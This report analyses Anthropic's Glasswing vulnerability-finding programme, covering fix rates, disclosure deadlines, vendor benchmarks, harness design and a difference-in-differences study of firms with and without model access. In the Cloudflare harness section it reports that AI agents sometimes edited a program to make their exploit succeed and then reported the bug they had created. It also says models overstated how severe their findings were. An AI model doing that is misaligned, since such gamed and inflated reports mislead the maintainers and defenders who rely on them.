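| September | 421 | 202 |
| November | 629 | 217 |

Anthropic's disclosure rules may explain part of this. The dashboard counts a patch once it exists, but Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing the full details, and the ledger may still list the flaw as reported until then. The November numbers fit this explanation. VulnCheck counted 5,083 ledger entries as either reported or fixed, close to the dashboard's total of 5,087 reported flaws. The two records therefore differ mainly in which flaws they list as fixed.

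But a 45-day wait can't explain the whole gap. The dashboard showed 421 patches when Garrity published his audit on 8 September. The wait for all of them should have ended by 23 October, yet the ledger listed only 217 fixes on 2 November. Either Anthropic is publishing more slowly than its policy suggests, or nobody is keeping the ledger up to date. In September, Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough.

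### The November audit

Garrity's later, harsher VulnCheck audit, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months while the number of fixes rose by only 15.

That small increase comes from the ledger, whereas the dashboard shows patches rising by 208 over the same period. Garrity's own list also weakens his argument, because he has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The claim that fixes have stalled therefore looks wrong, though fixes are rising much more slowly than findings.

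The number of duplicates, which Anthropic defines as entries that repeat another of its own findings, rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Anthropic counts flaws that were already known as "withdrawn", and that number rose by 174. Garrity took the rise in duplicates as confirmation of his warning that others would find the same flaws while Anthropic withheld them, but the duplicate count doesn't measure what others found.

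In early October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers who had asked for them (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By 2 November, its total for these reports had fallen to 3,225. The drop roughly matches the number of duplicates, so maintainers seem to have received well over a thousand reports of bugs that Anthropic had already told them about.

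Poireault, a reporter for Infosecurity Magazine, also describes the 5,276 entries that remained after duplicates and withdrawals were removed as validated vulnerabilities. They can't all have been validated, because more than half of the flaws Anthropic had reported by then went to maintainers without an independent check.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs, and Garrity concludes that the danger was overstated. He may be right, but flaws that users patch in time also go unexploited, so we would expect a low figure whether the programme was successful or pointless. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with similar flaws or similar companies.

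### Why maintainers have fixed so few

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. The 90-day window for most reports had just begun. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to look for those patches itself, with Claude's help, and probably misses some. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly by Anthropic's own reports.

The first reason no longer applies. Every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May had passed the 90-day mark by 20 August. The dashboard showed 421 patches in early September. Even if all of them were for the first 1,596 reports, nearly three quarters of those reports still had no recorded fix after 90 days. Some were duplicates or not real flaws, but it is hard to believe that most were.

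Some of the reported flaws with no known fix may have been patched without an announcement. In May, 9 of the 97 known patches had no advisory. But even if Anthropic had missed as many patches as it had found, the share of reported flaws with a fix would have been about 12% instead of 6%, which would still leave most of them unfixed.

That leaves the maintainers' workload. The two-week average that Anthropic gave in May for patching a serious flaw sounds manageable, but it can only include flaws that someone had already patched, and at the time that was 75 out of 530. The slow cases were still open, so the true average was almost certainly longer. (Companies that fix their own products also vary widely in speed.)

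Outside reviewers can't keep up either. Garrity calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report the whole backlog at the pace of the first 60 days. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported on 8 October that Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. Less than four weeks later, the dashboard showed almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

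These figures give a first estimate of f, the chance that a maker fixes a flaw before attackers use it. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%, twice the share in May. The earlier illustration used 60%. With 12%, the starting point in that table falls from about 19 units of prevented harm to about 4. The real figure should be higher, since maintainers will fix more of these flaws and some reported flaws are not real. But patches that arrive after an attacker has used the flaw should not count, and the dashboard cannot exclude them.

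Anthropic's spending in April went mostly towards finding flaws, with up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million for open-source security. The credits cost Anthropic less than their list price, so the real ratio is lower than 25 to 1. If Anthropic is right that fixing is now the bottleneck, more of the money should probably go to the people who fix flaws.

### What Anthropic has changed since

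The public report that Anthropic promised at Glasswing's launch was due by 6 July. Anthropic's May update, published 45 days after the launch, covered part of what it had promised, mostly in totals and a few examples. Anthropic said it would give much more detail once users had widely installed the patches.

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to open-source projects without human review. Penetration testers had assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

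This speeds up reporting by moving the checking to maintainers, who already have too little time. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that reports have already overwhelmed many projects, and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified serious reports. Projects can also pause the reports or leave the service. So the scanner may help well-funded projects a lot but do nothing for struggling ones, which probably have more unfixed flaws.

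In November, Anthropic also announced shorter disclosure deadlines (Help Net Security, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it will publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and all others after 45. Its reasons were that models now help write fixes and that other people are increasingly likely to find the same flaw.

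Anthropic had not been keeping to the old deadline. Garrity counted ten findings past it in June. In November, Anthropic was still holding serious reports that were more than 90 days old, and it is giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days before it publishes them.

Shorter deadlines could raise f by giving maintainers a reason to prioritize Anthropic's reports. They could also put users at risk, because a maintainer who could not fix a flaw in 90 days may well fail to fix it in 30, and attackers will then learn of an unpatched flaw. Anthropic will agree to longer timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. It also says it will keep agreeing on a workable rate with maintainers before it sends a large batch of reports, which may help tired volunteers more than any deadline would.

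### Firefox and curl

The makers' own results vary widely. Anthropic says Mozilla fixed all 271 vulnerabilities it found in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, so this figure is stronger evidence than a similar number of unconfirmed candidates. But Anthropic does not say how many were serious, or whether Mozilla put the same effort into its earlier search with Opus 4.6.

The curl project's first experience was very different. According to Garrity's summary of Stenberg's account, three of the five findings in its Mythos Preview scan were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a minor vulnerability.

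Firefox can be attacked in many more ways than curl. A browser has to run code from any website its user visits and display untrusted images, video and fonts, while curl mainly transfers data. Even if both programs were equally well written, we would expect a search of Firefox to find far more flaws.

Other AI tools had recently led to two or three hundred fixes in curl. Opus 4.6 had already searched Firefox, but that search led to far fewer fixes, which left more flaws for the next model to find.

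Mozilla's engineers also worked with the model directly, so they could adjust their tools and repeat a search that had gone badly. Stenberg received a single report from a scan that someone else ran. The results of one scan may depend as much on the person running it as on the model.

The two projects may also define a vulnerability differently. Stenberg's team counts a bug as a vulnerability only if an attacker could use it to do something curl is supposed to prevent. Mozilla may count more borderline cases, which would explain part of the gap between 271 and 1.

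Further scans by Anthropic provided a rough second test. By 6 November, curl had received 45 reports from the company, according to Poireault. Of the 34 it had published, the project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet decided on nine. It had still found nothing serious, so the condition of the code and the project's strict definition are now more likely explanations for the difference, and the single scan in spring a less likely one.

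Curl's maintainers confirmed six of the 25 reports they decided, a far lower rate than the penetration testers' 85 out of 97. The testers saw only findings rated high or critical, from 48 projects, while curl's reports may have included lower-rated ones. The testers also judged by Anthropic's disclosure criteria, whereas curl's maintainers know what their program is supposed to guarantee its users. For a project with limited time, the maintainers' verdict matters more.

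Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software is also heavily searched for flaws, was more positive than Stenberg. He told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including the raw ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Reports with a working exploit were especially useful because an engineer could verify them right away.

Firefox and curl are both well-known programs with experienced security teams. Most software, including most of what runs in a hospital or a water utility, has had much less attention than curl. A first thorough search of it would probably find many flaws, but there may be no one to fix them.

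### Cloudflare and the partners' totals

Anthropic does not say how many of Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs have been fixed. It also gives no figures for the claim that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Cloudflare's harness also contributed to the results.

It is not quite clear who found the more than ten thousand serious flaws that Anthropic announced in its May update. The update's opening credits Anthropic and about 50 partners together, but a later passage credits the partners alone. If the total includes the 6,202 flaws from the open-source scan, the partners found about 4,000. Most partners had each found "hundreds", which is consistent with either reading.

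The October figures are much larger. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scans added 5,500 by October. Partners and Anthropic had so far rated more than 33,000 of these high or critical. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reports in *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) that the partner data came from 33 organisations and that more than 9,300 patches had been released.

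That is about 3,900 flaws per organisation. Neither report defines "verified", and each of the 33 companies could easily have used its own standard. Outsiders cannot check these figures the way Garrity checked the ledger, because the partners have not published one.

Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, since most partners did not answer the survey. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. To reach five times the total, the other 167 or so would need to have found, on average, about four fifths as many flaws as those that answered. This seems optimistic, because most members joined in June and had at most two months to search, and companies with impressive results are more likely to fill in a survey about them.

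There were only 9,300 patches for about 134,500 flaws, or 7%. This is surprisingly low, because companies that repair their own code don't have to wait for volunteers and so should be quick. Anthropic gave this reason in May when explaining why users of Claude Security were fixing flaws faster than open-source projects. One patch can fix several flaws, and a company may sensibly leave many minor ones alone. The share of serious flaws with a fix could therefore be much higher, though Anthropic would then have good reason to publish it.

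These totals exclude the $1.5 million transfer that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop. The case is anecdotal evidence because Anthropic does not name the bank or say how many legitimate payments the model flagged by mistake.

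## What the restricted model adds to public models and good tools

The partners' totals count what defenders found with the restricted model, but don't show how much of that they would have found without it. Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes could all be real, for example, but Mythos Preview would have added little if a public model in a good harness would have led Mozilla to the same flaws.

To measure what the restricted model adds, someone has to test it and public models on the same code, with the same harness and budget. Several security companies have run parts of this experiment, but all of them sell products that their results could help advertise.

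### AISLE's test of small models

Fort's company, AISLE, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased in April and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. The main test used a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. The faulty code copies a credential from an incoming network message into a fixed-size space in memory. About 90 bytes of that space are free, but the code accepts up to 400, so the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker can use this to take over the machine.

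AISLE gave eight models one function, svc_rpc_gss_validate, with a note that it handles credentials from the network and that the sender's message sets their length. It asked each model once to find security vulnerabilities, without tools. All eight found the overflow. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The models did much worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on a number growing too large and wrapping round. One of the eight, GPT-OSS-120b, explained the whole flaw, and another came close. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code robust. Fort takes such reversals as evidence that no model is best at everything.

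AISLE also tested whether models raise false alarms. It used a short Java program that seems to let a user tamper with a database query but actually discards the user's input and sends fixed text. Several small models identified this, while many larger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported a serious flaw. But AISLE first ran this test in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 passes it. The program also comes from a well-known public collection that is almost certainly in large models' training data.

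Chase Brower, a reader, ran a better check by giving one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function. The model still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in the old code every time, but they called the repaired code safe in only 6 of 18 runs, and three of the six models never did.

The eight-out-of-eight result now looks much weaker, because a model that called every function vulnerable would also have passed that test. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones produces about 500 false reports along with the ten real ones. AISLE's models wrongly flagged the repaired function far more than 5% of the time, though that function probably looks more suspicious than ordinary code.

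### Recognising a flaw and finding one

The usual objection to AISLE's test is that recognising a flaw in a selected passage is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that AISLE did not show a cheap model finding the same flaws when pointed at a large program. AISLE knew which function to pick because Anthropic had already announced the flaw. Some of its prompts also contained hints, such as a suggestion to think about numbers wrapping round.

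Fort accepts that his results are an upper limit on how well these models would do in a fully autonomous search, but he replies that a well-designed harness chooses which code the model examines. Anthropic's harness ranks the files and sends copies of the model to the most promising ones, so a small model in a similar system would also see short passages with some context.

This answers part of the objection. A harness can cut a program into passages, but it can't add a hint about a flaw nobody has found yet. It also has to show the model thousands of sound passages for every flawed one, so false alarms become a serious problem.

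AISLE's 180 or so CVEs are better evidence, since its system found them in real programs. But AISLE used a range of models for that work, including some of Anthropic's, so the CVEs don't show that the small models in the test would have been enough.

### XBOW's comparison in one harness

XBOW, whose AI agents carry out penetration tests, ran a fairer comparison because it put the models in the same harness and made them search for flaws. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the benchmark, a set of open-source web applications, each kept at a version with a known flaw. An agent gets 80 actions, such as running a script, and passes only if it exploits the flaw in a way that XBOW's system can validate.

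Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. When both models could also read the application's source code, it missed 55% fewer. The practical benefit depends on how many flaws Opus 4.6 missed. If it missed 50 out of 100, a 42% cut means 21 more flaws found, but only about four more if it missed 10.

The difference from GPT-5.5 was smaller, and XBOW expected Mythos Preview to cost five times as much as an Opus model. So it asked whether a cheaper model with more time could do better for the same money. On its benchmarks the answer was yes, and Ziegler thinks running GPT-5.5 for longer is often the better choice. (SecurityWeek describes GPT-5.5 as ahead on a fixed token budget, but Ziegler's point is about cost. Token for token, he found Mythos Preview the most precise.)

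Given its price, then, the restricted model may have added almost nothing in May for a defender looking for web flaws. That may have changed, since Mythos 5 costs less than half as much as Mythos Preview did. The result may also differ for other software. In tests on Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, Mythos Preview found more real bugs than earlier models had, with fewer false alarms.

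Ziegler was less impressed by Mythos Preview's judgment. The model tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings, and it sometimes rejected a real flaw because the evidence did not exactly match what its instructions required. It correctly judged whether a script was safe to run against a customer's website 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had invited XBOW to test the model, which might have encouraged a favorable review. But XBOW sells a harness that can run on several models, which gives it the opposite incentive. Its conclusion that Mythos Preview is powerful but needs the right harness suits both companies.

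### Epoch AI's review

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, at 3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months.

Most of these benchmarks test exploit-building, where Mythos Preview's lead was already clear. Only Microsoft's CTI-REALM is explicitly about defence. It has a model read reports about attackers and write rules for detecting them. An early version of Mythos Preview has a score on it, so OpenAI's result on SEC-bench Pro is not the only published defensive score for a restricted model.

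The best models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark Epoch found for discovering flaws in source code, so it turned to public records. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing's credits may have paid for a lot of extra searching, which could have produced a large rise even with an older model.

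Epoch therefore said it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It said the model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better ranking of which flaws to fix first. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, also praised the lower rate of false alarms, as well as the speed of the scans.

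The claim about priorities is harder to accept. Maintainers rated Claude's findings much less severe than Claude did, and XBOW saw the same tendency to exaggerate. Mythos Preview may still be a better judge than earlier models.

Fewer false alarms could help defenders a lot even if the model found no additional flaws. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a month, though either of two tools may produce thousands more. The team would confirm 90 real flaws a month with a tool that is right nine times out of ten, and 50 with one that is right half the time. In the formula for defensive value, having fewer false alarms raises f, the chance that somebody fixes a flaw before attackers use it.

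### Semgrep's tests

Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, tests models on a flaw called an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. A hospital website has this flaw if a logged-in patient can read someone else's file by changing the record number in the web address. A scanner can't find the flaw by looking for a dangerous command, because the fault is a missing permission check.

Semgrep ranks the models by their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

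F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a program has 20 real flaws and a tool reports ten, eight of them real, the tool's precision is 80%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 53%. The F1 is lower than the ordinary average of precision and recall, 60%, because it gives more weight to the lower score.

In June, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reported these results, among others:

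| Model and harness | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Semgrep's harness | 61% |
| Opus 4.8 in Semgrep's harness | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 with a prompt and a simple harness | 39% |
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 37% |
| Opus 4.8 and 4.7 in Claude Code | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 without Semgrep's harness | 20% |

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It narrowly beat the best Claude configuration outside Semgrep's harness, at a cost of about $0.17 per flaw found. Despite the post's title, Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview or any other restricted model here. It also warned that this was one task, one dataset and one run. (The controls were a little loose too. Next to GPT-5.5's harness, the table notes that "Katie assumes, does not know".)

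Drew Dennison, Semgrep's chief technology officer, told SC Media that Mythos stood out for turning a hunch into a working exploit, rather than for detection. He thought no open-weight model was close to doing that. Dennison had been able to use the restricted model because Semgrep was a Glasswing member.

There are other reasons to give little weight to GLM-5.2's two-point lead. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software engineering benchmark that CAISI wrote itself, so that models could not have seen the tasks in training. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026), GLM-5.2's score had dropped to 26.8% by 14 August, well behind Opus 4.7's 36.4%. Semgrep says these results vary from run to run.

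Semgrep could publish a test of Mythos itself only after Anthropic began offering the model through Claude Security. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used four codebases with 144 known insecure direct object references (IDORs). Mythos found 20 of them (13.9% recall), with 80.0% precision. The public Claude Opus 5, given only a prompt, had 38.2% recall.

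The restricted model's much worse result is hard to interpret because the two systems had different tasks. Claude Security looks for many kinds of flaw, while the prompt for Opus 5 asked only for IDORs and explained how to look for them. Semgrep also used a different method to decide which of Mythos's findings matched a known flaw. And it could not run Mythos outside Anthropic's harness, so nobody can tell whether the model or the harness was responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, varied 6.5-fold in recall across three harnesses, and in one of them it did worse than Mythos.

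The test is still useful to buyers. A company that relied on Claude Security with Mythos to find its IDORs that August would probably have missed most of them. Two days later, Semgrep (2026) used the same comparison to promote its own scanner, which had found 63 IDORs that Mythos missed.

### What a harness contributes

Cloudflare has described its harness in more detail than most companies. Its first attempts used a single coding agent, which could usefully cover perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line program before its working memory filled up, according to Bourzikas. The later harness divides the work into eight stages:

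| Stage | What happens | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | Agents map the program and the places where outside input enters | Later agents share one map and wander less |
| Hunt | About fifty agents at a time each look for one kind of attack, and can run test code | Many narrow searches cover more than one broad search |
| Validate | A separate agent tries to disprove each finding and can't add its own | Fewer false alarms |
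| Gapfill | Areas that hunters barely covered go back in the queue | Hunters drift towards attacks that have already worked, and this corrects for it |
| Dedupe | Findings with the same cause become one record | Nobody has to read the same flaw twice |
| Trace | For a flaw in shared code, agents check whether an attacker's input can reach it in each program that uses the code | Flaws that outsiders can exploit stand out from the rest |
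| Feedback | Each reachable flaw starts a new hunt in the affected program | The search moves to where a flaw is exposed |
| Report | An agent writes up the result in a fixed format | Other software can sort and track the findings |

Bourzikas considers tracing the most important stage, because a flaw that attackers can't reach does little harm. A small company with a single program would presumably get less from tracing.

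Cloudflare hasn't published a measurement of what each stage adds. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) comes closest, estimating that one run of an early, single-session version found about half the bugs that several runs would catch. It gives no recall figure for the full harness because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in Cloudflare's code. Checking matters because agents sometimes edited a program to make their exploit work, then reported the bug they had created. The harness now runs every demonstration against the original code.

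Bourzikas also ran other leading models through the same harness. They found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but tended to stop before proving that an attacker could combine those bugs into a working exploit. This fits Epoch's conclusion that Mythos Preview's lead is larger in exploitation than in discovery, but Bourzikas gives no counts.

Cloudflare had also used Mythos Preview to improve the harness and tailor it to that model's strengths, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage. Some of the harness's quality therefore came from the restricted model, and Cloudflare would keep that benefit if it later switched to a public one.

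Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, give an extreme example of results that depend on the harness. They planted nine flaws in a C program of about 550 lines and searched it with a model of only 1.2 billion parameters. The system found all nine with a hand-built pipeline that included pattern matching, prepared test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors. Without the hand-built parts, the model triggered none of the flaws, though it pointed to two of the faulty lines.

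Riegler and colleagues had adjusted the pipeline over five versions to suit these same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other programs. Conventional tools found nearly all the flaws, and another part of the pipeline also found the one credited to the model. A defender could probably have left this model out and lost nothing. The researchers tested only one size of model, so the experiment can't show whether a larger one would have needed the pipeline.

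A good harness also has limits. In July, Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) examined the hardest of its codebases, which contained 27 known IDORs. Five models together found eight and the best of them alone found seven, so using several models, as Klarich and Cloudflare recommend, would have helped very little here. Semgrep's own harness found two of the 19 they missed.

### Separating the model from the harness

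The earlier invented example, in which a team found 10, 80 or 100 flaws, left out what the restricted model would find in a simple harness. Suppose that is 40:

| | Simple harness | Strong harness | Added by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Restricted model | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Added by the model | 30 | 20 | |

The restricted model finds 30 more flaws than the public model in the simple harness and 20 more in the strong one. The difference between these gains, −10, is the interaction between model and harness. Starting from 10 flaws, the model adds 30, the harness adds 70, and the interaction subtracts 10, which gives 100. The interaction is negative here because the strong harness guides the weaker model to some flaws that the stronger model would have found unaided.

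The interaction could also be positive. If the restricted model found only 15 flaws in the simple harness, it would add 5 there and 20 in the strong one, for an interaction of +15. In that case the model would mainly help companies that already have good security engineers. With a negative interaction, it would most help teams that have no harness.

A team that got the restricted model and built a harness in the same few months might wrongly credit the model alone for finding all 90 extra flaws. Some of the partners who reported finding bugs ten times as fast may have made this mistake.

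Defenders can also run both models. If the public model finds 80 flaws and the restricted model finds 100, including 70 of the same ones, the restricted model adds 30 that the team would otherwise have missed. The totals differ by only 20, so a proper comparison also needs the lists of flaws.

Published results exist for three of the four combinations:

| | Simple harness | Strong harness |
|---|---|---|
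| Public model | Semgrep in June: F1 of 17% to 39% | Semgrep in June: F1 of 53% and 61%; XBOW: Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 |
| Restricted model | Impressions and anecdotes | XBOW: 42% fewer misses than Opus 4.6; Semgrep in August: F1 of about 24% in Claude Security; Cloudflare: no counts |

Nobody appears to have published all four for the same task. XBOW's test isolates the model's effect in a strong harness, and Semgrep's June test roughly isolates the harness's effect on public models. Semgrep's harness raised GPT-5.5's score by 41 points, while the two models tested in it differed by only 8 points. But Semgrep built the harness with IDORs in mind, so it should help a great deal on an IDOR test. The 41 points can't be compared with XBOW's 42%, because the tasks and scoring differ.

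The evidence on the restricted model in a simple harness is only anecdotal. One XBOW tester who used Mythos Preview in Claude Code called it "a lot closer" to just telling a model to find something. Anthropic says that its engineers without security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. An unnamed person told Insurance Journal that the model finds more with a weaker prompt than earlier models did. If these accounts are typical, the interaction is negative, meaning that a good harness adds less to Mythos Preview than to public models, because Mythos Preview partly replaces the expertise that goes into a harness.

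XBOW's other results are mixed. When it removed access to the live website, Mythos Preview's performance fell sharply but the other models' fell more, which also suggests that Mythos Preview depends less on its tools. But its lead over Opus 4.6 seems to have grown when both models got the source code, so some resources help the stronger model more. Whether a better harness narrows or widens the gap between models may depend on which part of the harness is improved.

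Results also depend on who uses the model. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), security vendors consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and checked the findings. A company that gives the new model to its best engineers and the old one to everyone else will overestimate the difference between the models.

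Public models have also improved since XBOW's test. Opus 4.6 was the newest one available for comparison then, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5, which did far better than Opus 4.7 or 4.8 on Semgrep's benchmark. Because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ mainly in their filters, running both in the same harness would show how much defensive work Fable's filter blocks or redirects to a weaker model. Neither Anthropic nor its partners seem to have published that comparison.

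## A natural experiment: firms with and without access

Another way to look for the model's effect is to compare companies that had access with companies that didn't. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some of the world's largest software makers but not to others. All of them kept publishing flaws in much the same public databases. In a preprint dated 5 November, Mosk used those records to estimate how access changed the number of flaws companies published, the time they took to fix them and the number that attackers exploited. No other published study of Glasswing appears to have a comparison group.

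Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside event divides firms into groups, roughly as an experimenter would. But Anthropic did not choose its partners at random, as an experimenter would have.

### Comparing changes instead of totals

The group with access has 13 firms. Twelve are Glasswing's launch partners, which Mosk treats as having the model from April 2026, and the other is IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group has 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo, and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese majority ownership or control since September 2025, so none of them could join later. Mosk counted each firm's newly published vulnerabilities each month from October 2025 to September 2026.

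Difference-in-differences uses the change in a group without the model to estimate how much the group with access would have changed anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute everything else that changed in April to the model. Suppose published flaws rise from 30 to 90 a month at a company with access, and from 10 to 15 at a company without it. The second company's count grew by half. If the first company's count would also have grown by half without the model, it would have reached 45, so access accounts for the doubling from 45 to 90.

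Mosk's regression does this for all 280 firms at once:

log(1 + N_it) = α_i + δ_t + β × Access_it + ε_it

- N_it is the number of flaws that firm i published in month t. Mosk adds 1 because many firms publish none in a given month, and zero has no logarithm.
- α_i is a constant for each firm. It absorbs lasting differences, such as Microsoft's size.
- δ_t is a constant for each month. It absorbs anything that affected all the firms equally.
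- Access_it is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it got the model, and 0 otherwise.
- β is the effect of access, and ε_it is whatever the other terms do not explain.

Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the doubling in the example would give a β of about 0.69.

The method depends on the assumption that, without Glasswing, the partners' disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate as the Chinese firms'. Nobody can observe that, but similar trends before partners had the model would support it, and Mosk found no statistically significant difference between the groups' trends in those months. A gap opened in March, a month before the launch, but Anthropic said in its announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, which would explain the gap.

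Mosk also ran a placebo test using a pretend launch date of April 2025. The estimate was −0.034, close to zero. This makes a long-standing difference in growth a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out some other change that reached the partners in spring 2026.

### How many more flaws the partners published

Mosk's main estimate of β is 0.784, which means access raised disclosures by about 120%. The partners had published an average of 29 flaws per firm each month before the launch, so this is about 36 more per firm each month.

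The partners' actual average rose much further, from 29 to about 116. The regression gives CrowdStrike, which rarely publishes a flaw, the same weight as Microsoft, even though a few very large firms account for most of the increase. Using a Poisson regression, which gives more weight to firms with many flaws, Mosk found that the partners' disclosures roughly tripled relative to the Chinese firms. The 120% is therefore a better guide to a typical partner than to the group's total.

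High-impact vulnerabilities, those whose potential damage is above the median for all CVEs, rose by about 150%, so the extra flaws were not mainly trivial. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, also roughly doubled. The increase therefore did not come mainly from memory errors, which AI tools find most easily because these errors make a program crash.

Mosk's data suggest that the partners did not use the launch to publish old flaws they had been holding back. Mosk checked how long each flaw had waited between receiving its CVE number and publication. The median wait fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change relative to the Chinese firms. A short wait does not prove that a flaw was discovered recently, though, because a company may request a number only when its fix is ready.

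The figures on who found the flaws are harder to interpret. These are monthly averages per Glasswing firm, with the increases calculated from Mosk's figures:

| Who found the flaw | Before access | After access | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 3.9 | 31.9 | 27.9 |
| Outsiders | 17.9 | 54.0 | 36.1 |
| Unknown | 7.3 | 29.7 | 22.3 |
| All | 29.2 | 115.5 | 86.4 |

The eightfold rise in internal finds is the strongest sign that the model helped, because those teams had it. Mosk calls it the most direct evidence in the study. But outsiders contributed more of the increase, and most of them did not have the model. (A few probably did. If an Anthropic or Google researcher finds a flaw in Microsoft's code, it counts as an outside find.)

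Reports from individuals with no stated employer also tripled, from about 11 to 33 a month. These people presumably had public AI tools, and publicity about Glasswing may have drawn them to its partners' products. Outside reports rose by about 90% relative to the Chinese firms. Giving the partners' own staff a model does not directly explain that rise, so some of the 120% probably has another cause.

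### Large companies that were not launch partners

Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five banks. This comparison is more useful for this report's question because these firms could use the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as could an American hospital or software maker outside Glasswing. The Chinese firms were cut off from Anthropic's public models too, and Mosk describes them as relying on weaker domestic ones. The comparison with them therefore measures the combined effect of Mythos Preview and any other American models the partners used, relative to Chinese tools.

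The estimate against the 26 firms is 0.339, or about 40%. Mosk stopped this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing when it expanded on 2 June.

| Comparison | β | Change in disclosures | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | 0.784 | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| 267 Chinese firms, Poisson method | 1.136 | +211% | +75% to +454% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with a separate step for Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | +63% | +3% to +158% |
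| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May | 0.339 | +40% | −5% to +107% |
| Placebo launch in April 2025 | −0.034 | −3% | −21% to +18% |

The percentages and ranges follow from Mosk's estimates and standard errors. The 40% figure just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but a test that treats each partner as one observation gives a p-value of 0.031, which meets it.

The better comparison group is one reason to expect a smaller figure, and the shorter period is another. The estimates against the Chinese firms, measured from shortly before the partners got the model, were only 0.24 and 0.52 in the first two months of access, and most of the growth came later. If Mosk had been able to follow a clean group of American firms through September, the 40% might have grown too.

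Some of the 26 firms may also have had the model already, which would make the estimate too low. Cloudflare, one of the 26, wrote on 18 May that it had received Mythos Preview a few weeks earlier. It publishes so few CVEs that this hardly affects the result. But Anthropic gave access at launch to more than 40 organisations besides the partners, and these could have included other firms in the group.

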